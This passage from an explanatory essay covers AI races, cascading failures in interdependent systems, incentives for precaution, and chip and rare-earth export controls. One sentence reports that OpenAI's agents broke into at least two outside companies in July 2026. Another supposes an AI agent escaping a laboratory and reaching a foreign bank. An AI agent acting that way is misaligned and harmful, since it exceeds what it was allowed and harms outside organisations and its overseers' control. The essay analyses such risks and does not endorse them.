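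Defenders of the race have a stronger reply to Ding, which is that AI, unlike electricity, can help improve itself and already does a growing share of AI research. If a small lead lets a country improve its models faster, the lead could grow until it mattered in every field. Arbel and Tokson answer that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. Past leaks support them, but those leaks happened when people did most of the research and published much of what they learned or took it elsewhere. Neither side has evidence yet from a period when one country's AI did nearly all the research in secret.

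### Racing and ordinary growth policy

A government can be in a hurry without racing. Suppose a new AI control system for the power grid would be worth 10 a year to a country, and the government is considering a year of extra tests. It compares the 10 it would lose by waiting with the expected losses that the tests would prevent at home.

| | Cost of waiting | Losses prevented at home | Decision |
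|---|---|---|---|
| **No reward for being first** | 10 | 15 | Test |
| **A rival would win lasting export sales worth 8** | 18 | 15 | Launch |
| **No reward for being first, but most losses fall abroad** | 10 | 6 | Launch |

A government is racing only when waiting would hurt it more because a rival would get the technology first. When most of the losses would fall abroad, it takes the same risk without racing. An agreement to slow down together would not be enough to stop it, because it would also need a reason to take other countries' losses into account.

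By this test, most of the AI Plus plan is ordinary growth policy, since China would want productive factories even if the United States made no progress. Competition to find software flaws is much closer to a race. Europe's postponement is partly both, because companies worried about falling behind foreign competitors but also about the cost and confusion of complying.

Governments act on the payoffs their officials believe in. If a president thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything, waiting looks extremely dangerous, and the country will race whatever its rivals are doing. One way to test such a belief is to ask whether the government would still want the same speed if its rivals verifiably slowed down. A health ministry buying software to read scans would still want it, but Bessent's case for keeping the American lead would be much weaker.

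## How failures spread through connected systems

When a government launches a control system before it has finished testing it, the possible damage depends on what else relies on the system and whether those users could manage without it. Part of Manheim's third premise is that interdependence makes such losses larger. Simple arithmetic shows why, and how much good backups can help.

### When every part has to work

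Manheim's formula for the chance that a system fails when it needs all its parts can be written as 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ), where Fᵢ is the chance that part i fails and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the parts. If ten parts each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system's chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. With a hundred such parts, it is about 63 per cent. Manheim notes that the system's failure rate is less than the sum of its parts' rates but far more than their average.

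Backups greatly lower the chance that a system stops if they fail independently of the parts they replace. Suppose each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and has an equally reliable spare. The chance that both fail that year is one in 10,000, so a system that depends on a hundred such pairs has only about a 1 per cent chance of stopping.

But a part and its spare often share something, such as a building that can flood or software with a bug. If a tenth of each part's failures come from a cause that also disables its spare, each pair has a failure rate of slightly over 0.1 per cent.

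| Chance that the system stops in a year | 10 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| No spares | 9.6% | 63% |
| Spares that fail independently | 0.1% | 1% |
| Spares that share a tenth of their failures | 1.1% | 10% |

The shared causes account for only a tenth of each part's failures, yet they make the whole system about ten times as likely to stop. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes an unusual shared cause. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. A company that keeps a second copy of its data in the same region has little protection against a war there.

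Shared causes also make very large losses more likely. If a hundred farms each have a 1 per cent chance of stopping in a given year, and they fail independently, an average of one farm stops each year, and the chance that ten or more stop in the same year is less than one in ten million. If the farms instead stop only when a single server they all use fails, the average is still one farm a year, but all hundred stop together in one year out of a hundred, on average, and none stop in the other years. Food stocks and neighbours can make up for one missing farm much more easily than for a hundred.

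### Cascades, single points and common flaws

A single point of failure is a part that a system needs and nothing else can replace. Single points of failure, cascades and common-mode failures each need a different kind of protection.

| | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Single point of failure** | The only bridge to an island closes | A second bridge |
| **Cascade** | A power line fails, and its load overloads the next line | Spare capacity, or a switch that isolates the damaged part |
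| **Common-mode failure** | A software bug stops every pump of one model | A pump of a different model |

An operator who misjudges the danger can easily buy the wrong protection. For instance, a second pump of the same model helps when the first one wears out, but it doesn't protect against a bug that both pumps share.

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some failures are hard to contain. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Operators must respond at once when a nuclear reactor is losing its cooling water, for example, while a loosely coupled system such as a university can postpone a class when a lecturer falls ill. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and so complex that small failures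 combine in ways nobody expects, as they did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

Adding safety devices doesn't always help. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that they make a system more complex, and that workers may rely on one another to notice a problem. Managers may also feel safe enough to run the system faster. Even if accidents are inevitable, as Perrow argued, they may be rare. A plant that has one serious accident in 10,000 years would fit his theory as well as one that has an accident every decade, so the theory can't be used to estimate how dangerous a particular system is.

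### When two networks need each other

Manheim concedes that real dependencies are more complicated than the basic formula, and cites work by a group of physicists on networks that rely on one another. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, give the example of power stations and the computers that control them. The computers need electricity, and the stations need the computers. In their model, every station relies on one computer, and that computer relies on the same station. Each also has to stay connected to the main body of its own network. A failure can then pass back and forth:

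1. Some power stations fail, and the computers that rely on them stop.
2. The loss of those computers splits the communication network, and any computers outside its main body stop as well.
3. The stations that relied on these computers stop, which splits the power network further.
4. The process continues until no more stations or computers stop.

The researchers measured how much random damage such a system can take. A single network with random links, averaging k per node, keeps a large working core as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial damage. Two such networks that depend on each other need about 2.4554/k. If nodes have four links on average, a single network loses its core only when 75 per cent of its nodes fail, but the pair collapses at about 39 per cent. The formulas give these results for very large networks:

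| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually towards nothing as damage increases, whereas in the dependent pair about 31 per cent of the nodes still work at the threshold and a little more damage leaves none. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, show simulations of this collapse with 128,000 nodes. Near the threshold, the share of working nodes hardly changes for many stages of the cascade and then suddenly drops to zero. During those stages, an operator who watched only that share could easily think the worst was over.

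Dependence between networks can also reverse the effect of having a few nodes with very many links. In a single network, these hubs keep the other nodes connected when some fail at random. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and stop working when that node does. Networks whose nodes have very unequal numbers of links are therefore more robust than more equal networks when they stand alone, but more fragile when they are paired.

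Reducing how much networks depend on each other can help, even if they stay connected. Havlin and colleagues report that the collapse is abrupt when 80 per cent of the nodes depend on the other network but gradual when only 10 per cent do. Some communication servers, for example, have emergency power and can keep running when the local power station fails.

The model probably exaggerates the danger in some respects, because nodes stop as soon as they lose contact with the main body of the network, and nobody repairs anything or reroutes power. Havlin and colleagues illustrate the model with a map of Italy, which had a national blackout in September 2003. In their example, the failure of one power station eventually blacks out more than half of the system. They matched each server to the nearest station, so the map shows how such a blackout could spread but doesn't reconstruct the real one.

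The initial damage a pair of networks can withstand also depends heavily on the number of links. With four links per node, the pair collapses only after more than a third of the nodes fail, a loss that would already be a disaster. With an average of 2.5, losing less than 2 per cent is enough, although a single network of the same kind could lose almost 60 per cent before collapsing. The model is good evidence that mutual dependence can make a collapse sudden, but judging whether a real power grid is near the point of collapse would require detailed knowledge of that grid.

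### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Financial links can protect banks as well as endanger them. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that borrow from one another and invest the money. Each bank must pay outside creditors, such as depositors, before it repays other banks. If its investments do badly, it may have to sell them early at a loss, and it defaults if the sale does not raise enough money. The banks that lent to it may then default too.

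In this simplified example, ten banks can each absorb a loss of 5. One has a shortfall it cannot cover and passes it on to the banks that lent to it. The table shows how many of the other nine fail.

| How the banks lend to one another | Shortfall of 30 | Shortfall of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to all the others | 0 | 9 |
| Each bank lends to only one other, in a ring | 5 | 9 |
| Two separate groups of five, in which every bank lends to all the others in its group | 4 | 4 |

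With a shortfall of 30, dense links are best, because each of the nine lenders loses about 3.3 and survives. In the ring, one lender takes the whole 30, absorbs 5 and passes 25 to the next. Five banks fail before the loss is small enough for the sixth to absorb. With a shortfall of 90, dense links ruin all nine lenders, because they share the loss equally and can absorb only 45 between them. Five banks survive if they have no links to the group in trouble.

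Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. For shocks up to a certain size, a network in which every bank's debts are spread equally over all the others is the least prone to contagion, and a ring is the most prone. Above that size, dense networks become fragile, and networks of weakly connected groups are less so. This supports the conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that such systems are "robust-yet-fragile". A long calm period is therefore poor evidence of safety, because the links that keep small losses from spreading would also spread a large one.

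However, separating banks into groups can leave more of the loss with the first bank's customers. In the example with two groups, the four lenders that fail absorb only 20 of the 90, and depositors and other outsiders bear the other 70. In the dense network, outsiders bear 45. Harmon, Stacey and colleagues (2009) found in *Networks of Economic Market Interdependence and Systemic Risk* that, before the 2008 crisis, finance also linked industries that otherwise had little to do with one another.

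These results do not necessarily apply to factories. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast them with models of production in which how much the whole economy fluctuates depends on how unevenly the links are distributed, not on how dense they are. The links are uneven when, for instance, a few companies supply many others.

### The only factory for a pigment

Carmakers relied on Xirallic, a pigment that gives car paint a glittering shine, which the German chemical company Merck made at a single factory in Onahama, Japan. The factory closed after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. According to CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011), Chrysler restricted orders for cars in ten colours, and Ford slowed production of cars in one shade of black and three of red. Ford's dealers could not order some of its large vehicles in black. Merck said it would be difficult to move production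 to another plant.

The Onahama factory was a single point of failure for competing companies. A second paint supplier would not have protected a carmaker if both suppliers bought their pigment from Onahama. But the harm was small, because customers could choose another colour. Merck resumed operations at the factory on 8 May, about eight weeks after the earthquake, and planned a second production site in Germany, according to CHEManager's *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan*.

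The wider effects of the earthquake are among the best measurements of a cascade through supply chains. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) had data on the suppliers and customers of roughly half of all Japanese companies, including almost all those with more than five employees. They compared companies with links to the disaster area, direct or indirect, with companies that were more distant in the supply chain. In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was lower by these amounts:

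| Link to a company in the disaster area | Reduction in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bought from it | 3.8 |
| Sold to it | 3.1 |
| Bought from one of its customers | 2.8 |
| Sold to one of its suppliers | 2.1 |

The disruption therefore reached companies that had no direct dealings with the disaster area, though it weakened with distance. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. They estimated that the reduction would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. Interdependence more than doubled the estimated loss, which strongly supports this part of Manheim's premise. However, the cascade reduced growth for a year and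 did not come close to stopping the economy.

### When the same software fails everywhere

Software makes common-mode failures easier, because a supplier can change millions of machines at almost the same time. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so people with no direct link to CrowdStrike missed flights and medical appointments. Spare computers didn't help if they had received the same update. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and some customers needed days to recover.

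In the Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026, a shared flaw led to a cascade of failures. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect that made the servers directing traffic to its email service stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary events had combined to raise the load: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft's Teams service had shifted to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The servers could have handled this load without the defect, but some stopped responding, and the service automatically redistributed their traffic. *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that the failures then cascaded from one group of servers to another.

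The outage closely fits Perrow's theory because individually harmless events combined unexpectedly and an automatic response acted faster than people could. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect had been dormant since July and that the outage affected 74 countries. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that 450 million users had no email for nearly a day. Several other Microsoft services also malfunctioned, including companies' security tools. Haranas lists police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers affected.

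An automated process can cause widespread trouble even without a hidden defect of this kind. In February 2026, Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for many websites, ran a job to remove unused blocks of internet addresses. The job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. Haranas reports that it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of those that customers had brought to the service, before engineers reversed the change, and that the disruption lasted six hours.

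### Flaws that AI finds

The Microsoft outage was one of several in the same week. The next day, a router problem at a Federal Aviation Administration site in Arkansas disrupted radar data and communications with aircraft, leading to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. Deutscher reports that American officials ruled out cyberattacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the authorities believed the outages happened because companies were fixing security flaws on a much larger scale than before. AI models had found thousands of flaws in a few months, and administrators who must install fixes quickly have less time to check what else those fixes might break.

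If Clayton is right, the AI race can make shared systems more fragile in this way even if no AI system misbehaves. Companies have to weigh the risk of hurried repairs against the danger of leaving the flaws open. But the explanation is general and fits some cases better than others. Microsoft's main defect dated from July, so a hurried repair in November cannot fully explain its outage.

A flaw in a cryptographic method is harder to repair than a flaw in one company's program. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and did not name the methods. Two banks on different continents may have no dealings with each other and use software from different suppliers, yet encrypt their messages with the same method. A practical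 attack on that method would threaten both banks at once, along with any backup that used it. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect newer American standards, so a replacement exists, but every organisation that uses a weak method still has to switch.

AI failures can also spread to organisations that took no part in the work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies, according to Axios.

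### How far this is from a catastrophe

None of these failures came close to the threshold Arnscheidt and colleagues use for a global catastrophe, which would now mean more than 800 million deaths. The earthquake and tsunami of 2011 killed nearly 20,000 people, but the damage that then spread through supply chains was mostly lost sales. Engineers ended the Microsoft outage in about a day and the Cloudflare outage in six hours. Even the pigment factory was working again within two months.

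To kill on that scale, a similar failure would have to cut off something people cannot do without, such as food, clean water or the fuel to deliver them, and last longer than stocks and substitutes. A city with three days of food can survive a one-day failure of the payment system that shops use to order more, but a failure of three weeks could be deadly if nobody found another way to place orders.

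Slow repairs also make separate failures more likely to overlap. A town might have two water pumps that fail independently, each about once a year. If a repair takes one day, the chance that the second pump fails before the first is working again is about 0.3 per cent. If it takes 58 days, as the reopening of the pigment factory did, the chance is about 15 per cent. Interdependence can lengthen repairs without causing more breakdowns, for instance if the town must wait for a part from a factory that has lost its own supplier.

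The most dangerous delays arise when the people making repairs need the system that has failed. Engineers restarting a power grid have to talk to one another, but phone networks need electricity. Batteries and generators usually keep the phones working long enough, but a much longer blackout could exhaust the generators' fuel and stop the pumps that supply more. In the failures described above, people had alternatives that still worked. Carmakers had other paints, and Amazon's customers had other data centres. A catastrophe would require the damage to reach most of those alternatives as well.

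People's responses to a disaster can limit the damage or add to it. A country with plenty of grain may sell it to one without, but if every exporter bans sales abroad because it fears a shortage, importing countries may go hungry even though the world has enough grain. Arnscheidt and colleagues criticise early research on global catastrophes for equating the risk with the triggering event, such as an asteroid impact, and neglecting how society would respond. They also describe research on "simultaneous stresses", in which a society faces several problems at once that it could handle separately, such as a cyberattack, a war and a poor harvest.

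A record of quick repairs therefore suggests that the world can recover from failures that leave most of it intact, but it is much weaker evidence about a failure that disables the repairers. Small failures can make a large one less likely, however, by exposing unnoticed dependencies. The earthquake led Merck to plan its second site for the pigment, and after the February outage Cloudflare promised better tests and closer monitoring for unusually widespread changes. A company is more likely to act on such a lesson if it expects to bear more of the next loss itself.

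## How interdependence changes the incentive to be careful

Manheim's third premise is that interdependence both enlarges losses and weakens each actor's reason to take care. For example, a company that would bear the full loss from its own breakdown may still decline to prevent one if a neighbour could cause the same loss anyway. Only some ties weaken the incentive in this way, since people who depend on each other can also have more reason to avoid a breakdown.

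### Protection that a neighbour can undo

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with the example of airline luggage. An airline can pay to screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines, which it rarely has time to screen. By Kunreuther and Heal's account, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta and reached Pan Am as transferred luggage. Computer networks have a similar weakness, because a virus that infects one machine can often reach the others from inside.

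Suppose an unprotected company has a chance p of suffering a loss L through its own systems, and each of its k unprotected neighbours has a chance q of passing the loss on to it. Protection costs c and removes only the company's own risk. It helps only if no neighbour causes the loss anyway, which has a probability of (1 − q)ᵏ. The company therefore pays for protection only if

c < pL(1 − q)ᵏ

If p is 0.2, L is 1,000 and q is 0.2, the company will pay up to 200 for protection when it has no unprotected neighbours. With one unprotected neighbour, it will pay up to 160. With ten, it has an 89 per cent chance of suffering the loss however careful it is, so it will pay only about 21.

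The formula assumes that suffering the loss twice is no worse than suffering it once, which fits bankruptcy or a catastrophe better than petty theft. It also assumes that one failure can harm every neighbour, as a computer virus can. But a bomb destroys only one aircraft, so the more airlines there are, the less likely each is to receive a given dangerous bag. The table compares these two cases when no neighbour has protection.

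| Unprotected neighbours | Most a company will pay if a failure can reach all of them | Most it will pay if a failure can reach only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 128 | 162 |
| 5 | 66 | 163 |
| 10 | 21 | 163 |

As a computer network grows, the most a company will pay for precautions falls towards zero, whereas an airline's limit never falls below 160. Having many neighbours therefore does little to discourage care unless a single failure can reach all of them.

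### Both protect, or neither does

Now suppose that protection costs 180 and there are only two companies, A and B. Each cell gives A's expected cost and then B's, so lower numbers are better.

| | B protects | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | 180, 180 | 380, 200 |
| **A does not** | 200, 380 | 360, 360 |

If B protects, A pays 180 by protecting and expects to lose 200 otherwise, so it protects. If B does not protect, A expects to pay 380 by protecting and 360 otherwise, so it does not protect either. The companies can therefore end up with both protecting or neither. Both would be much better off if both protected, since that would halve their costs, but a company that expects the other not to protect has no reason to do so first.

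This is a problem of trust, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would rush even if it knew the other would be careful. The same model produces a prisoner's dilemma if protection costs between 200 and 360. Neither company then pays for protection, regardless of what it expects the other to do, though both would be better off if both paid. If protection costs less than 160, both companies pay for it without needing to trust each other.

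### What a race adds

A race makes protection more expensive, because a company also loses time installing it. Suppose protection costs 150 in equipment and staff, and the delay costs another 30 if a rival is close behind. The next table applies Kunreuther and Heal's formula to a company on its own and to one with an unprotected neighbour.

| | On its own (will pay up to 200) | With an unprotected neighbour (will pay up to 160) |
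|---|---|---|
| **No race (protection costs 150)** | Protects | Protects |
| **Race (protection costs 180)** | Protects | Does not protect |

This company gives up protection only when it faces both the race and the careless neighbour. This supports Manheim's view that interdependence is what makes races dangerous, at least for precautions whose cost is near the limit. The company would keep protection in all four cases if it cost 50, and would decline it even with no rival and no neighbours if it cost 250.

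A larger loss also makes protection worth more. With ten unprotected neighbours, the company would again pay up to 200 for protection if L were about 9,300 instead of 1,000. In this model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, a large enough shared danger can therefore restore an incentive that competition has weakened.

### How one company can change the rest

A single company can sometimes move a whole group from neglect to care, or back again. Suppose four companies share a network, with the same risks as before. Protection costs A 180, B 120, C 150 and D 190. At first none of them has it, so each has three unprotected neighbours and would pay at most about 102. If a regulator or a large customer then persuades A to protect, the others follow one at a time:

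| Company | Cost of protection | Unprotected neighbours when it decides | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 | 2 | 128 |
| C | 150 | 1 | 160 |
| D | 190 | 0 | 200 |

By the end, A has no unprotected neighbours either. It would now pay up to 200 for protection, so it keeps its protection even if the regulator loses interest. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, call such a sequence "cascading" and use "tipping" for a change by one company, or a small group, that leads all the others to follow.

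The sequence can also run backwards. If only A is in a race, and the race raises its cost of protection from 180 to 210, A drops its protection. D then has one unprotected neighbour and will pay only 160, so it stops too. C follows, and then B, which leaves all four unprotected.

Some companies have far more influence than others. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, screening costs each of two airlines 85. A third airline is much more likely to pass on a bomb. If it doesn't screen, screening is worth at most about 71 to each of the other two, so neither screens. Once it does, screening is worth at least 90 to each of them, so both screen too. In a computer network where an infected machine threatens all the others equally, the smallest group whose precautions can lead the rest to take precautions consists of the companies that pose the greatest danger to others.

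### Shared dangers that work differently

People may also take less care when others take more. Someone surrounded by vaccinated people has less reason to get a vaccine, because they are unlikely to catch the disease. By contrast, burglars who notice an alarm may try the house next door, which gives that household more reason to buy one. Hidden protection helps everybody, because thieves cannot tell who has it, so each person has little reason to pay for it. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of LoJack, a concealed device for tracking stolen cars, in which buyers received less than 10 per cent of the total benefit.

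A company can also inspect what its neighbours send, which makes its internal precautions more worthwhile. Kunreuther and Heal noted that the Israeli airline El Al screened transferred bags, although other airlines did not. If such a filter cut q from 0.2 to 0.02, a company with ten unprotected neighbours would pay up to 163 to protect against its own failures, compared with 21 before.

The model describes incentives and does not measure how companies behave. It treats protection as all or nothing and assumes everyone knows the risks. It is most convincing where one failure can ruin many companies and nobody can block its effects. An AI company may see its position this way if it believes a rival's accident would be just as catastrophic for it as its own.

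### Suppliers and the edge of a collapse

Supply chains weaken the incentive to be careful in another way. The model by Elliott and colleagues has a "precipice", a point where a slight weakening of every supply relationship stops production. Each company there acts sensibly but considers only a small part of the benefit of its reliability.

In the earlier example, every company needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If each relationship works 85 per cent of the time and one company raises the reliability of its own relationships to 86 per cent, its chance of producing rises by only about 0.8 percentage points, because its suppliers are no more likely than before to have goods to deliver. If every company did the same, each one's chance would rise by about 3.8 points, because its suppliers, and their suppliers, would also fail less often.

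A company compares the cost with the 0.8 points, whereas a planner would compare it with the 3.8. The difference grows as the network approaches the precipice. In a long enough chain, the benefit of a small improvement by everybody becomes very large, so a planner would always pay to move the network away from the precipice. A single company doesn't have this incentive because it can't move the network on its own.

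Reliable suppliers can also make companies complacent. A company needs only one working supplier for each input, so if its suppliers rarely fail, it can spend less on looking after them. Spending more is also pointless if its suppliers rarely have anything to deliver. The incentive to spend is strongest between these extremes, which helps explain how a network can settle near the point of collapse without anyone choosing it.

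Contracts do little to solve this, because much of the work is hard to observe. Elliott and colleagues mention garment makers in New York who visit their suppliers' workshops and question odd instructions to catch mistakes. A customer can hardly check whether a supplier is as careful with its own suppliers.

A break in a supply relationship can be very expensive. In March 2000 a fire stopped production at a Philips chip factory that supplied the phone maker Ericsson. Ericsson lost sales estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars and later left the mobile phone business. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants, which cut the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. These cases show that companies depend heavily on particular suppliers, but neither involved the sudden collapse of a whole economy.

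The model also requires that a company can get some inputs only from its existing suppliers. A phone maker cannot buy a custom chip from whoever has stock, the way a bakery can usually buy flour. Relying on a broad market therefore carries much less of this danger.

### Trade as insurance

Trade can help steady a country's income when a shock hits at home. Caselli, Koren and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diversification Through Trade* that many shocks hit a whole country, whatever it produces. When a drought or a political crisis cuts output at home, companies that trade can buy what they need abroad, and when customers at home stop spending, they can sell to foreigners. Economists have often expected trade to make income less stable instead, because it leads countries to specialise, and a country that depends on copper suffers when the price of copper falls.

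One study modelled trade using data on 24 sectors in 25 countries from 1972 to 2007, and compared each country's income with what it would have been if trade barriers had stayed at their early 1970s level. On average, lower trade costs reduced the volatility of income by 36 per cent, and the largest reductions were about 80 per cent. The benefit of spreading risk across countries was on average eight times as large as the effect of specialisation, which increased volatility in just over half of the countries.

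The benefit depends on how volatile the partners' economies are and whether their good and bad years coincide with the country's own. Suppose a country's income typically varies by 10 per cent a year. If it gets half its income from home and half from a partner with the same volatility, and their good and bad years are unrelated, the variation falls to about 7 per cent. If the two always have good and bad years together, it stays at 10 per cent. If their good and bad years are unrelated but the partner's economy is twice as volatile, it rises to about 11 per cent.

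This is the best evidence here that interdependence can lower risk, but it has limits. The comparison comes from a model, and Caselli and colleagues acknowledge that direct studies of trade and volatility disagree. They ended the period studied at 2007 because their model leaves out the causes of the financial crisis, and they did not examine whether trade makes economies depend more on a few very large companies. Volatility measures ordinary good and bad years, so a country could have much steadier income and still face a greater danger of a rare collapse, just as dense links between banks absorb small losses but spread large ones.

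Partners can also help a damaged country recover. A country whose power stations fail can import generators, fuel and engineers from places that still have power. Germany could replace Russian gas partly because other countries had gas to sell. Partners can help only if they escaped the same disaster and are willing to share, so a tie to an unaffected country is more useful than one to a neighbour on the same power grid.

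### Ties that neither side wants to break

Interdependence may also restrain governments. The political scientist Joseph Nye argues that "entanglement" between countries makes them less likely to launch cyberattacks that would also harm the attacker. Suppose an attack on a rival's payment network would be worth 30 to a country but cost it 50 in lost trade, so it holds back. If it first moved most of that trade elsewhere, the attack would cost it only 10 and the restraint would disappear.

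Entanglement discourages countries from deliberately harming each other, much as a large shared hazard can restrain them in a technological race. But a country that is very unwilling to attack its trading partner may still be careless with a technology that could harm both. Entanglement is also weaker when one country needs the tie much more than the other, because the less dependent country can threaten to break it.

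### Chokepoints as leverage

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that such imbalances are common because global networks tend to develop hubs. People use hubs because they save trouble, but a hub also gives power to the government that can control it. That government can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect.

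They examine SWIFT, which banks around the world use to send each other payment instructions. The United States and its allies had enough legal authority over SWIFT both to collect information from it and to exclude other countries. On the internet, the United States gathered vast amounts of information but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. No country has comparable control over the world oil market, because buyers can turn to many sellers.

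A chokepoint is often also a single point of failure. A fire at a supplier and an export ban have the same immediate effect on a factory that runs out of an essential part. But a government can time a ban to do the most harm, and it can ban several products at once. A manufacturer that buys magnets and battery materials from separate Chinese companies is unlikely to lose both supplies to a fire, but a single decision in Beijing could stop both.

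### Chips and rare earths

The United States controls a chokepoint in the supply of advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly extended its export controls to limit what Chinese companies can obtain. Some of these companies responded by renting computing power in other countries. BIS (2026) presented its latest rule as a way to stop this workaround.

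Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Anyone supplying the controlled chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and data centres that work together count as one. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers.

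China has a similar advantage in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as motors, magnets and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, exporters have needed licences for seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are critical for high-performance magnets. In October 2025, China announced controls on five more. Baskaran (2025) noted in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the new controls also covered products containing even traces of Chinese material. The United States had long applied its chip controls to foreign-made goods in much the same way.

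China suspended the October measures for a year after trade talks with Washington. A day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The licences for the seven other metals remain in force.

The suspension gives some support to Nye's argument, because each country could do the other serious harm and so far neither has done as much as it could. But the leverage also creates uncertainty for everyone who uses these materials. A carmaker has to plan for the possibility that a dispute about AI chips will leave it without magnets, even though the dispute has nothing to do with its cars or its suppliers.

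### Whether decoupling calms a race

Countries that fear a chokepoint may try to stop depending on it. Farrell and Newman report that the Chinese government appears to have seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018. Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT after the Ukraine crisis of 2014 also strengthened Russian interest in alternatives. However, China had already made domestic chip production a goal in its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015, so the ZTE ban probably accelerated an existing policy.

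Ending dependence on a rival's supplies can be dangerous because a country may need those supplies most while it builds its own. In June 2026, China imposed export controls on ten American organisations, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, in response to an American blacklist. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* judged the move largely symbolic for China's magnet exports, but warned that it could raise the cost of American efforts to become self-sufficient and delay them.

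The strongest argument that chip controls calm the AI race is that they widen the American lead. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the teams' enmity, or 0.4 in the earlier example. If controls double the lead and leave enmity unchanged, the safety level rises to 0.8. If they double both, it stays at 0.4. If they double the enmity but China finds enough chips elsewhere to keep the lead from growing, it falls to 0.2.

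Controls could also help if they left China so far behind that it stopped trying to win. But DeepSeek took only four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, which suggests that the gap has not always been that wide. As long as Chinese companies believe they can catch up, controls start another race, to build a complete chip industry. That race also creates pressure to hurry, though it brings less immediate danger than a race to deploy powerful AI.

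Decoupling may also remove a means of slowing the race later. As long as Chinese companies need American chips, the United States can estimate from licence applications how much computing power they use, and a future agreement on pacing could make access to chips conditional on safety. If China relied entirely on its own chips, the United States would lose this information and leverage. An agreement on pacing would still need to reassure China that the United States was not merely protecting its lead.

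Separate systems are more robust in one way. If two countries make their own chips with different equipment, a flaw or earthquake that stops one industry may leave the other running. But the world gets the full benefit of this spare capacity only if the countries will sell to each other in an emergency. Full decoupling would also give up much of the protection that Caselli and colleagues attribute to trade.

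Decoupling would hardly change some dangers. An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory can reach a Chinese bank over the internet whether or not the two countries trade in chips. Decoupling could therefore remove much of the economic reason for restraint while leaving the shared hazard in place. Broad decoupling seems more likely to speed up the AI race than to calm it, unless it puts one country clearly out of contention. Second suppliers for a few critical inputs would provide much of the same robustness with less damage to trust, particularly if neither country used them to prepare for a complete break.

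### Which ties raise the risk

The same two countries can have several of these ties at once, with different effects:

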